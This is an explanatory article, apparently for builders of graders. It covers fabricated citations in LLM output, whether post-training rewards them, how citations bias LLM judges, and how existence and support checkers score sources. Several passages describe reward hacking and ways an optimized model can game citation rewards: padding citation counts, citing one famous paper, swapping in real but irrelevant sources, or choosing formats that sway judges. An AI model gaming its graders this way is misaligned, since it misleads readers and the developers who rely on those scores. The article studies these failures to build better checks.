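
Asking for citations did harm even where good ones existed. On questions about well-known works, the rate across all the models rose from 16% to 45%. The prompt required at least two citations, which may partly explain the rise, since a model with one relevant work to cite still had to supply another.

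### Would a grader reward the fabrication?

Naboulsi also trained a small preference model whose only inputs were four features of an answer: the number of citations, how well they followed a standard format, how plausible the authors looked, and how plausible the venues looked. None of these indicated whether a source existed. He trained the model on answers from two of the families and tested it on the third, where it ranked the post-trained model's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs.

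Nearly all of that preference came from the number of citations, and almost none from plausible authors or neat formatting. The base model averaged 0.09 citations per answer and the final post-trained version averaged 1.31. When Naboulsi kept only pairs with equal citation counts, the preference fell to 52%, and 856 of the 904 remaining pairs were ties.

Half of the training answers behind the 86% figure came from base models and half from post-trained ones, and Naboulsi mentions no human votes in the training. The result shows that citation features are enough to tell the two kinds of output apart in a new model family, but not how heavily companies' reward models weigh those features. The crowd votes in *Search Arena* are better evidence of that weighting, though they come from a different setting.

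### Is it reward hacking?

If training rewards answers that look well sourced, fabrication should rise during post-training, and the table shows that it did. Each cell gives the share of answers with any citation, then the share with a fabricated one, across all four prompts.

| Stage | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21% / 9% | 19% / 9% | 5% / 3% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 62% / 36% | 67% / 29% | 55% / 34% |
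| After DPO | 80% / 51% | 84% / 41% | 76% / 49% |
| Final release | 80% / 53% | 84% / 41% | 76% / 49% |

Most of the rise came during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and no grader scores its output. Reward hacking is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the rise, unless graders helped choose the examples. DPO, which trains on preferences, added a smaller rise.

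Dividing the second figure by the first gives the share of citing answers that contained a fabrication. This share stayed between about 60% and 65% at every stage in OLMo 2, and between about 43% and 49% in the larger Tülu model. Only the smaller Tülu model got clearly worse, from about 44% to 66%. The base models' shares come from few answers, but the pattern suggests that post-training mostly made these models cite more often, without making their citations more reliable.

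Naboulsi's more specific prediction failed. He expected fabrication to rise fastest on questions about obscure but real works, where a model is unlikely to remember the source but a citation would look reasonable. Instead, it rose at about the same rate for obscure and well-known works. With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he predicted. He added three more checkpoints, which raised that chance to 83%, and the estimated effect was then slightly in the opposite direction.

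One of the added checkpoints was a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, which behaved like a post-trained one: asking it for citations raised its fabrication rate from 48% to 72%. Naboulsi does not know why. Qwen's developers may have included questions and answers in its early training data, which would make it a base model mainly in name. In the larger set, the post-trained models' fabrication rate rose from 35% to 75%, almost the same increase as before.

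The main rival explanation is instruction-following. Post-trained models do what users ask, so a model asked for two citations when it can't look anything up will invent some, even if no reward ever favored invention. The length control can't rule this out, because a request for citations is also an instruction. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that a proper test would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes with it.

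Instruction-following seems the simpler explanation for these results, given the large jump at supervised fine-tuning and the failed prediction. But either explanation gives grader builders reason to worry. These models readily invent sources when required to give more citations than they can recall, and a reward for citation count would create that pressure in every answer. The study covers only open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters and no web search, so the rates may be very different for current systems that can look up sources.

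### Citations can change a judge's view of a claim

Citations can affect whether an LLM judge accepts a claim even when it cannot open the sources. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) tested this in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* with a benchmark called AuthorityBench. They paired true and false claims with real and fabricated citations in all four combinations, and compared each model's responses with those it gave to the same claims without a citation. A separate model, which had the correct answers, labeled the responses as right or wrong.

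Attaching a fabricated citation to a true claim raised the error rate in all seven models. The increase was 22 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 20 for GPT 5.4 mini, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3 for DeepSeek V3.2. Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven, by up to 16 points.

Fabricated citations reduced errors on false claims by 7 to 14 points for Llama, Claude and GPT, and increased them slightly for two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini. Khurana and colleagues' description of the overall problem as deference to authority does not fit the first three models very well. They made more mistakes on true claims and fewer on false ones, as they would if a citation made them more inclined to reject the claim it came with.

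Some of that suspicion may have been reasonable. Half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, and for general-knowledge claims even the "real" citations borrowed details from works in law, science or medicine. Error rates on true general-knowledge claims with fabricated citations reached 78%, far higher than for legal claims. If a claim about a film cites a medical journal, there is good reason to doubt the citation, even if the claim is true.

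Whether an invented paper was attributed to an elite or an obscure journal made no consistent difference, but the citation's format did. Opening a sentence with "According to" and the source was usually the most harmful format, and giving just an author and a year was usually the least. The error rate varied by 4 to 17 points between formats, so an optimizer can adjust the format to change the error rate, regardless of whether the claim is true.

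Hou and colleagues recommend giving LLM judges access to the cited documents. If that is too expensive, a developer can remove the citations before the judge grades the rest of the answer. Miroyan and colleagues similarly turned off a search-enabled model's inline citations when they entered it in a general chat arena, so that the citations would not sway the votes.

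## Checking that cited sources exist

Removing the citations stops them from swaying a judge, but then the grade no longer reflects the quality of the sources. The cheapest way to bring the sources back in is an existence check, which has four steps:

1. Extract the claim-citation pairs from the text.
2. Resolve each link or identifier.
3. Compare the title and authors with the records in bibliographic indexes.
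4. Sort the citations into real, fabricated and unverifiable.

Each step makes mistakes, and a mistake in the first three can look like a fabrication in the fourth.

### Extracting the citations

A parser is enough if the text has a regular format. Onweller and colleagues' parser cleans up the spacing in a Markdown report, removes blocks of code (which can contain text that looks like citations) and builds a tree of the document's parts. It then collects numbered references, footnotes and links, expands ranges such as "1-3" and merges duplicates. Because it uses no language model, the same report always produces the same pairs. Naboulsi used a language model for this step. A language model handles citations in running prose better than a parser does, but it can misread them.

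Extracting references from PDF files is much less reliable. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, checked the references in 50 survey papers about language models. The first version of the study reported that 17.0% of citations could not be traced to a source. The corrected version found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

Software errors produced most of the original figure. A DOI is a permanent code that identifies a publication. When the PDF reader lost the space after a DOI, the software attached the next words to the code and couldn't resolve it. The software also treated pieces of tables as references, and it extracted nothing from 16 of the papers. None of the 939 citations that the first version labeled phantoms turned out to be fabricated. For the second version, İlter read the reference lists from the authors' source files.

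A grader usually receives generated text directly and can avoid PDFs. If extraction fails, it should still record that failure rather than a missing source.

### Resolving links and identifiers

To check a web address, the software requests the page and reads the status code the server returns. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, did this for ten systems with web search. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the cited addresses failed. The researchers then looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and called it stale if the archive had a copy and hallucinated if it had none. Hallucinated addresses made up 3% to 13% of all cited addresses.

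Separating stale links from made-up ones helps a developer find the cause of dead links. About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent were stale, which suggests that it had found real pages through an outdated index. Four other OpenAI models had no stale links, so they had probably made up all their dead ones.

"Hallucinated" is a slightly strong label, because many real pages are missing from the archive. Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, but these omissions would make the rates too high.

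Some servers also refuse automated requests for pages that a person can open. In a second experiment, servers refused requests for 7% to 17% of addresses, mostly at academic publishers. Rao and colleagues found that 99.7% of the pages they audited in a browser were live, so they did not count refusals as dead links. A grader that counts refusals as dead links, as Onweller and colleagues' link test does, rewards a model for avoiding journal articles.

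For a DOI or similar identifier, the software also has to compare the registered title with the cited one. İlter found 30 real works cited with another work's identifier. İlter also found two fabricated references that had the identifier of the real paper they distorted, so resolving the identifier seemed to confirm them.

### Matching titles and authors

If the identifier is missing or fails, the software searches indexes such as Crossref and OpenAlex for the title. İlter scored the similarity of two titles by how few single-character changes turn one into the other, counting a score of at least 85% as a match and 50% to 85% as a partial match.

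Eight of the 13 fabricated references partially matched real works. İlter calls nine of the 13 *chimeric*, meaning they combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One cites Self-Refine, a real paper from 2023, with invented authors and the words "with GPT-4" added to its title.

Comparing author lists flagged only two of the nine. Five had titles so altered that the search never found the real work, so there was no list to compare. İlter found the others by reading the entries.

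Some checkers also give authors too little weight. A Stanford student project by Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, scores each candidate record as

score = (2t + a)/3 + y + 0.3j

where t, a and j are the similarities of the title, authors and journal on a scale of 0 to 100. The year bonus y is 40 for an exact match, 15 for a year that is off by one and 5 for a year that is off by two. The citation passes if the title similarity and the score are both high enough, with 70 as the threshold for each. A real title with the right year and completely wrong authors scores 67 + 40 = 107, so it passes easily.

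### Real, fabricated or unverifiable

Under Naboulsi's rule for near misses, a citation like that is a fabrication. Crediting Harding's study of Wexcombe's street lighting to another paper's authors is also a fabrication, but dating it to 2020 instead of 2021 is only a metadata error, because the reader can still find the work.

The rule should tolerate small mistakes in names. İlter counted a reference as an error rather than a fabrication when an author's first name was wrong but the paper was still identifiable.

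A failed search does not prove that a source is fabricated, because every index leaves out many real works. The academic indexes, for example, do not cover US court opinions, so a search there finds neither a genuine federal ruling nor an invented one. Naboulsi looked up legal citations in CourtListener, a database of court opinions, and recorded those he could not match as unverifiable. He left state courts out of the study because CourtListener's coverage of their unreported decisions is incomplete.

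A checker should also distinguish technical failures from searches that find no match. İlter labels an entry "not found" if every search finished without a match, and "not checked" if a search failed or the entry had too little text to search for.

A grader then has to decide how to score unverifiable citations. If they count as fabricated, a model loses points for citing theses, local records and other works that indexes tend to miss, probably including Wexcombe's annual report. If they count as real, an optimizer can invent sources of kinds the grader cannot look up. Giving them no credit and no penalty reduces both problems, though a model could still fill its answers with unverifiable citations to look well sourced.

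### How Naboulsi's pipeline performed

Naboulsi's software extracted 40,840 citations and searched for them in five databases, though it had only limited access to one of them.

| First verdict | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 8,860 | 21.7% |
| Fabricated | 17,504 | 42.9% |
| Unverifiable | 14,476 | 35.4% |

These verdicts were not accurate enough to use. In a pilot, Naboulsi labeled 50 citations without seeing the software's verdicts, and the automatic search matched his labels on 46% of them. Since 44 of the 50 were real, at least 21 of the 27 mismatched citations must have been real works that the search failed to confirm.

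He therefore had a language model with web search review every citation that the first search had not confirmed. This raised agreement on the pilot sample to 96%, though a program that called every citation real would have scored 88%. On a harder sample of 150 citations from the main study, chosen to include more fabrications, the full pipeline was right about 72% of the time, compared with 55% for always answering "real". It caught 78% of the fabrications. Naboulsi was the only person labeling, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have disagreed with him.

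The pipeline had also accepted the first search's "real" verdicts without review, because only about 4% of them had been wrong in the pilot. In the main study, 8 of a sample of 20 citations with "real" verdicts were fabricated. Naboulsi then had the language model review the 6,852 "real" citations that could change whether an answer counted as fabricated, and it reclassified 27% of them as fabrications. Among answers that cited sources, the share with at least one fabrication rose from 51% to 56%.

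This error affected some prompts more than others. When the prompt asked for citations, 26% of the citing answers depended on unreviewed "real" verdicts, compared with 15% when it asked only for a longer answer. This is why asking for citations seemed to do less harm in the uncorrected figures.

The error rate may have changed so much between the pilot and the main study because the pilot used answers from a commercial model and the main study used answers from open models. An existence checker's error rate on one model's citations is therefore weak evidence of its error rate on another's.

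The reviewing model's standards also shifted partway through the study. On questions about well-known works, the share of citations it judged real fell from 66% to 55%, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. The shift began when the model started doing fewer searches, but its verdicts stayed stricter after the number of searches recovered. A builder can detect such drift by regularly running the same set of labeled citations through the grader.

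### Fabricated references in published papers

Fabricated references are now common enough in research papers that publishers and conferences need existence checks too. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They could not find some cited titles in any index even in papers from before chatbots became common, so they counted only the increase above that earlier share as hallucinated citations. In August 2025 the increase was 0.39% of references on arXiv, a large archive of preprints (papers posted before peer review). It was 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a social science archive. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these four collections gained about 147,000 hallucinated citations in 2025.

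Subtracting a baseline removes most ordinary index misses from the total, but it does not show which references are fabricated, so a grader cannot use this method on a single answer.

Other audits also found sharp increases. An audit in *The Lancet*, summarized in Badalova and Mayr's *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), found that 1 in 2,828 biomedical papers from 2023 contained a fabricated reference, compared with 1 in 277 from early 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE, a computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found more than 100 accepted papers with hallucinated references at EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference.

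Review catches few nonexistent citations. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. When bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references later appeared in journals, 85% of those references remained.

Automatic checkers can help, but they raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had verified 71 of the references by hand and found problems with the other 33, including some metadata errors.

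| Tool | Problem references missed (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 1 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 2 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 4 | 28 |
| HalRef | 9 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 15 | 20 |

False alarms matter more when fabrication is rare. At arXiv's rate of 0.39%, a set of 10,000 references would contain 39 fabrications. At the error rates in the table, RefChecker would catch about 38 of them but also flag about 5,000 real references. Those error rates come from only three documents, and the tools may do better on cleaner files, but even a far lower false alarm rate would leave most flags wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed only 30 of its 464 initial candidates after manual checks.

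Human review is therefore an important part of the new rules. GPTZero, which sells AI detection software, says its detector will screen every reference submitted to EMNLP 2026 and that senior program committee members will examine whatever it flags. The conference may reject, without review, any paper with an unverifiable reference and may bar its authors from submitting in 2026 and 2027. If the committee applies that wording literally, it could punish authors for citing real works that are hard to find.

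ICLR, a machine learning conference, also rejects papers with hallucinated references without reviewing them, and treats such references as a violation of its code of ethics. ACL, another language processing conference, requires papers it rejected for this reason to go through the normal resubmission process. Badalova and Mayr report that ACL's final checks in 2026 found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 papers it had already accepted.

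ArXiv imposes a stricter penalty and requires stronger proof. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors risk a year's suspension if there is "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as a citation to a nonexistent paper. After that year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, they can submit only papers that have already been accepted elsewhere. Research integrity experts welcomed the rule but told Times Higher Education that it may be impossible to enforce at scale.

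### Training a model to cite real works

Goyal used an existence check as a training reward. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which had to cite medical literature from memory, without a search tool. The reward for an answer was

R = (N_valid − 2 N_invalid)/N − 0.1 k/|S|

Here N is the number of references, N_valid and N_invalid are the numbers that passed and failed the check, and k/|S| is the share of sentences without a citation. An answer with no references scored −1.

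Goyal trained the model with GRPO on questions about COVID-19 and tested it on 40 other medical questions, with four answers to each. The share of fabricated references fell from 85.5% to 76.7% after 750 training steps, then rose to 79.7% by step 1,479. The drop is too large to be chance, but the rise could be. A larger Llama model without this training fabricated 68.5% of its references, fewer than even the best version of the trained model. A reward is a poor way to teach a model new references, though it can encourage the model to use the ones it remembers.

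A model could exploit this formula by citing a single famous paper in every answer. A ten-sentence answer with one real citation scores 0.91, while an answer with eight real references, one fabricated reference and a citation in every sentence scores only 0.67. Goyal checked whether the trained model had started citing less and found that it averaged 7.7 references per answer, up from 7.2 before training.

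The model did learn to leave out DOIs. The share of references with one fell from 54% to 14%. Goyal sees this as more careful citing, because an invented DOI can lead to the wrong paper, but leaving out the DOI also makes a reference harder to look up.

Goyal's checker is adapted from CheckIfExist, which flagged almost half of the good references in Badalova and Mayr's test. In Goyal's test on 47 references, the adapted version wrongly rejected only about 8% of the good ones and accepted no bad ones. Any checker that rejects poorly indexed works will push a model toward famous ones. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89 during training, which fits this pattern, but Goyal's explanation that the model remembers famous papers better could also account for the rise.

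### Passing with real but unhelpful sources

A model can satisfy the reward that Goyal calls "unspoofable" without helping the reader. One test question was about how cannabidiol, a compound in cannabis, affects liver enzymes. Before training, the model cited a study on that subject, but afterward it cited better-known research on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. An existence check accepts real papers on any topic, so it cannot penalize this change.

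A model that can search the web can cite existing sources even more easily, because almost every page it retrieves is real. Rao and colleagues gave three such models a tool for checking their own links and let them revise their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This helps readers, but the models reached a near-perfect link score after only a few rounds of revision, and the researchers did not test whether the new pages supported the claims.

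More searching can also reduce the share of citations that are supported, even when the links work. In Onweller and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.6's share of supported citations fell from 80% to 58% as the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150. GPT-5.4's share fell further, and the average drop for the two models was 42 percentage points. At 150 calls, 99% of GPT-5.4's links and all of Claude's still worked.

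In the test set from *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), 98.4% of links worked but only 18.4% of citations supported their claims. The researchers deliberately put errors into many of the claims, so these figures don't measure citation quality in ordinary text.

The claim about road accidents in Wexcombe fails an existence check because the study it cites, by Pell and Strand, is invented. An optimizer can pass the check by citing any real study of road safety and leaving the claim unchanged. A reader could have found that the first study was invented by searching for its title, but would have to read the real one to learn that it never mentions Wexcombe.

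## Checking that a source supports the claim

To catch a real road-safety study that never mentions Wexcombe, a grader has to compare the study's text with the claim. This usually takes five steps:

1. Split the generated text into sentences or smaller claims.
2. Restore any context that a claim needs to make sense on its own.
3. Fetch the cited passage.
4. Decide whether the passage supports the claim.
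5. Combine the decisions into a score for the whole text.

Designers make different choices at each step. Depending on those choices, the four sentences about Wexcombe can score anywhere from 25% to 67%.

### What counts as support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual definition of attribution, in a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A sentence s is *attributable* to a passage P if a typical reader would agree that "According to P, s". P can consist of several passages, which the system has to supply along with the sentence.

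Sentence B fails this test because, according to Harding, the lamps cut the bill by 35%. It would still fail if Harding were wrong and the true saving were 60%. Rashkin and colleagues leave truth and the quality of the source to other measures.

A source can support a claim without stating it outright. In one of the study's examples, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and the month his first solo album came out, which supports the statement that he was 25 at the time. Readers differ on how much reasoning of this kind to allow, so five people rated each item. They otherwise had to reject any text that changed even a slight detail or left out important context.

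Support also differs from topical relevance, and a scorer that detects one well can be poor at detecting the other. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested scorers on both. To test relevance, it mixed the passages behind an answer with similar-looking passages from other questions. An embedding model, which compares texts by their general meaning, ranked a correct passage first 93% of the time, compared with 59% for an entailment model. On short claims that people had labeled as supported or not, the entailment models did better, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 compared with about 0.6 for similarity measures. Harding's study is on the same topic as sentence B, so it would get a high similarity score.

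### Splitting the text and restoring context

The simplest unit to check is the sentence, which *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) used for most of its tests. But a sentence can be partly right. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split biographies into *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

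Splitting a sentence into separate claims shows a writer which part is wrong and allows partial credit, but it doesn't seem to make the yes-or-no decision on the whole sentence more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024) compared eight checkers with and without splitting. Splitting changed each checker's average accuracy by between −3.3 and +1.2 points and required two to four times as many checks.

Without its context, a sentence can appear to be supported by the wrong source. Read alone, sentence C could be about any town, so a study that found a one-third fall in accidents in another town would support it. The full claim is that night-time road accidents *in Wexcombe* fell by a third within two years *of the switch to LED lamps*. Rashkin and colleagues call such a standalone paraphrase an *explicature*. A sentence too unclear to have one fails. Their raters judged clarity before they saw the source,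 because people who can see the source tend to fill in missing context generously.

A language model can write these paraphrases. In *MiniCheck*, GPT-4 changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but this did not improve any checker's average accuracy. One likely reason is that the documents already shared a context with the claims, so a checker could infer what was missing. An optimizer can choose a source from another context, as in the road-safety example, so a grader used under optimization should keep the paraphrasing step.

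### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao and colleagues' ALCE was the first benchmark to score citations automatically. Let sᵢ be a sentence and Cᵢ the set of passages it cites. An entailment model φ takes a passage and a sentence, and outputs 1 if the passage entails the sentence and 0 otherwise.

recall(sᵢ) = 1 if Cᵢ is not empty and φ(all passages in Cᵢ joined together, sᵢ) = 1; otherwise 0

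*Citation recall* is the average over all sentences. Despite the name, it does not measure how much of the subject an answer covers.

*Citation precision* looks for citations that contribute nothing. A citation c is irrelevant if it fails to support the sentence alone and the other citations support it without c:

φ(c, sᵢ) = 0 and φ(Cᵢ without c, sᵢ) = 1

A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Citation precision is the average of these scores over all citations. Two sources that each support the sentence both score 1, because careful human writers often cite more than the minimum.

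For Wexcombe, only sentence A has a recall of 1. Harding contradicts B, C's source does not exist, and D has no citation. Citation recall is therefore 1/4, or 25%. The answer has three citations and only the council's report scores 1, so citation precision is 1/3, or 33%.

The precision formula gives no credit for partial support. Suppose A also cited a press release that mentions the new LED lamps but not how many there were. The press release does not support A by itself, and the council's report is enough without it, so it counts as irrelevant. Precision falls to 1/4, the same as if the model had cited an unrelated document. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. They tried using ChatGPT to identify partial support, with poor results.

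They also score fluency and correctness, because high citation scores alone are easy to get. An answer copied whole from the top search result had 99.4% citation recall and precision.

### The share of supported claims

Min and colleagues scored a text y by the share of its atomic facts that a trusted source supports:

f(y) = (number of supported atomic facts in y) / (number of atomic facts in y)

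A model's FActScore is the average, over the prompts it answers, of the share of atomic facts in each response that a trusted source supports. The trusted source was Wikipedia, whatever the text cited, so FActScore does not test citations. That was a sensible choice for the systems of the time. In biographies from Perplexity AI, a search-based system, 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones had citations, so having a citation was almost no indication that a sentence was supported.

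Suppose the trusted sources for Wexcombe are the council's report and Harding's study.

| Sentence | Atomic facts | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| A | The town replaced 4,200 street lamps; the new lamps are LEDs; this happened in 2019 | 3 of 3 |
| B | The new lamps cut the lighting bill; the cut was 60% | 1 of 2 |
| C | Night-time accidents fell; they fell by a third; this took two years or less | 0 of 3 |
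| D | The new lamps brought changes to the town | 1 of 1 |

The score is 5/9, or 56%, more than twice the citation recall. B gets half credit because the bill did fall, and D passes because a lower bill is a change. The score also depends on how finely the software splits the text. If it kept B as one fact, the score would be 4/8, or 50%.

Min and colleagues assume that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not conflict with itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of their method, keeps these assumptions. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come close to meeting them. A research report usually does not, because its main finding matters more than a date and its sources often disagree.

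The formula doesn't measure what a text leaves out. An answer with only sentence A would get 100% on both the score and citation recall. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of facts and the share of refusals alongside the score.

### How to score filler

Sentence D lowers citation recall because it has no citation, although few readers would want one. Gao and colleagues did not exempt such sentences because almost all the sentences in their answers needed a source. Long reports have more transitions and summaries, so a designer may want to exempt those sentences.

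A grader can leave sentences that need no citation out of the count or give them full marks. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives them full marks in a method for training models to write research reports. An LLM judge scores each uncited sentence 0 if it is a factual claim that needs a citation, and 1 if it is only a transition, a summary of cited claims or a restatement of the question.

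| Treatment of D | Citation recall | Recall after adding another sentence like D |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a citation (Gao and colleagues) | 1/4 = 25% | 1/5 = 20% |
| Left out of the count | 1/3 = 33% | 1/3 = 33% |
| Full marks (Zhu and colleagues) | 2/4 = 50% | 3/5 = 60% |

Excluding filler from the score is the safest choice when a model is optimized for that score, because adding or deleting filler then has no effect on the result. If filler gets full marks instead, each filler sentence makes an imperfect answer look better supported. Both approaches depend on the judge recognizing filler correctly, since a factual claim mistaken for a transition goes unchecked.

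### Three kinds of checker

A *general entailment model* learns from pairs of texts labeled by whether the first makes the second true. ALCE uses one with 11 billion parameters. *MiniCheck* argues that such pairs are too simple for learning to check generated text against a source. A generated sentence may contain four facts, and the evidence for each may be spread over several sentences of the source.

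A *purpose-built checker* learns from examples designed for these difficulties. In one of two methods for making MiniCheck's training data, GPT-4 wrote documents in which a claim followed only from two sentences together, as a 35% saving follows from the old bill and the new one. It then wrote versions without one of those sentences. Only the full document supports the claim, so the checker has to learn to look for every piece of evidence. About 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset were enough to train MiniCheck.

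A *prompted LLM judge* needs no special training. It can grade on a scale, explain its decision and read a long source in one pass. It may also answer the same question differently on different runs.

*MiniCheck* lists what it cost in 2024 to run each checker on a test set of about 13,000 claims:

| Checker | Kind | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| T5-NLI-Mixed (11 billion parameters) | general entailment | $7.39 |
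| FT5-ANLI-L (770 million) | general entailment | $0.24 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 (770 million) | purpose-built | $0.24 |
| GPT-3.5 | LLM judge | $4.75 |
| GPT-4 | LLM judge | $107 |

A small model's size determines its cost, so a purpose-built checker is no cheaper than a general one of the same size. It is more accurate, though, and came close to GPT-4's accuracy on this test. More recently, Ding and colleagues estimated that an LLM judge costs about 100 times as much as the small scorers.

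These differences matter most in training. Zhu and colleagues' main run produced 71,680 reports. If each had 30 claims, checking every claim once would take about 2.2 million checks, which at the 2024 rates would cost about $40 with MiniCheck and $18,000 with GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues used a mid-sized open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as the judge.

### Long sources

ALCE's passages are only 100 words long, and a sentence can cite at most three of them. Real sources are often far longer than a small checker can read at once. The version of MiniCheck that Ding and colleagues tested reads up to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. The usual solution is to cut the source into *chunks*, check the claim against each one and keep the best score:

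support(claim) = max over j of M(chunk j, claim)

M is the checker's score for one chunk. *MiniCheck* uses the same rule across documents, so a claim passes if any single document supports it. This works well when one paragraph contains all the evidence, as it does for many simple facts.

The checker fails when the evidence for a claim is spread across chunks. Suppose Harding never states the 35% saving but gives a lighting bill of £400,000 in chapter 2 and one of £260,000 in chapter 5. Together these support the claim, but no chunk contains both figures, so the checker rejects a correct claim. Splitting the claim into atomic facts does not help, because calculating the percentage requires both bills. Splitting does help with a claim such as "the bill was £400,000 before the change and £260,000 after it", because each half can be checked against a single chunk.

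Taking the maximum can also let bad claims through. If chapter 1 quoted the lamp supplier's promise of a 60% saving, a checker that read only that chunk might accept sentence B, and the 35% in a later chapter would not change the result. Long sources also give the checker more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepts a bad claim on 1% of chunks, independently, the claim has about a 40% chance of passing if the source has 50 chunks.

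A grader can reduce these problems by giving the checker the few most relevant chunks together, or by using an LLM judge that can read the whole source. It is unclear how much joining chunks helps a small checker. *MiniCheck*'s test sets do not require a checker to combine widely separated evidence, so good results on them are only weak evidence that a checker can do so.

### From verified quotes to training rewards

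Developers began training models on judgments of support before these automatic scores existed. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model that answers questions using web search. The model writes a claim, the title of a document and a quotation from that document. The software can restrict the model, as it writes the quotation, to text that appears word for word in the retrieved page. Under this restriction, the model could not cite a study like Pell and Strand's, because there would be no page to quote.

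A real quotation may still fail to support the claim, so human raters judged whether each answer was *plausible* (a reasonable reply to the question) and *supported* (the quotation was enough to show the whole answer was true). They also chose the better of two answers. Menick and colleagues trained a reward model on 33,242 of these comparisons and used it to pick the best of several answers and to provide the reward in reinforcement learning.

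Raters found 36% of the model's answers to 121 questions that called for explanations both plausible and supported before reinforcement learning, and 46% after it. When the reward model also chose the best of 16 answers, the share rose to 67%. The answers did not become more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of adversarial questions, partly because a page about a fictional world can support an answer that is false in reality.

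Menick and colleagues gave the reward model the quotation but not the page around it, so that it would have the same information as the people using the system. As a result, it could not detect a quotation taken out of context.

ALCE made it possible to do the selection without human ratings. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatically measured citation recall. On the sample of factual questions that people also rated, automatic recall rose from 75.3% to 83.9%, while recall according to the raters rose from 74.7% to 79.3%, about half as large a gain. On explanation questions the gains were closer, at 10.2 points for automatic recall and 8.9 points according to the raters.

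The next step was to use such scores in training. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) did this and measured the results with ALCE's own recall and precision. Pham and colleagues study a simpler reward, the share of sentences that a checker accepts:

R(y) = (1/n) × (number of sentences with g(sentence, P) ≥ κ)

Here n is the number of sentences, g is the probability of support estimated by a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, κ is a threshold, and P is everything the system retrieved for the question. The reward does not depend on citations. If the system had retrieved the council's report and Harding's study, A and D would pass and the Wexcombe answer would score 50%. Models trained on this reward learn to copy from the passages.

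Zhu and colleagues grade individual citations, using recall and precision prompts they adapted from an earlier system called DR Tulu. For recall, the judge rates a cited claim as fully supported (1), partially supported (0.5) or not supported (0). For precision, it marks whether the cited text contains key information for the claim (1) or not (0). The score for each claim is the F1 of the two.

The three-point scale for recall addresses the partial-support problem in ALCE, but it is much more lenient than AIS. A claim counts as fully supported if "most information in the statement is supported by or extracted from the snippet". It counts as partially supported if more than half of it matches and a small part is missing or contradicted. A judge could reasonably rate sentence B as partially supported, since the lamps did cut the bill and only the figure is wrong. B would then have a recall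 of 0.5, a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. A scores 1, C scores 0 and D, which is exempt, scores 1, so the average is 67%.

The full citation reward is 0.6 times this average plus 0.4 times a format score:

format = v × m × (0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n)

In the format score, v is the share of citations that point to a retrieved source, m is the share of cited claims that are long enough to be meaningful, d measures how evenly the citations are spread through the text, and n is the number of different valid citations divided by six, capped at 1. The Wexcombe answer has v = 2/3, m = 1 and n = 1/3, so its full citation reward is a little over 0.6, even though a cited source supports only one of its four sentences.

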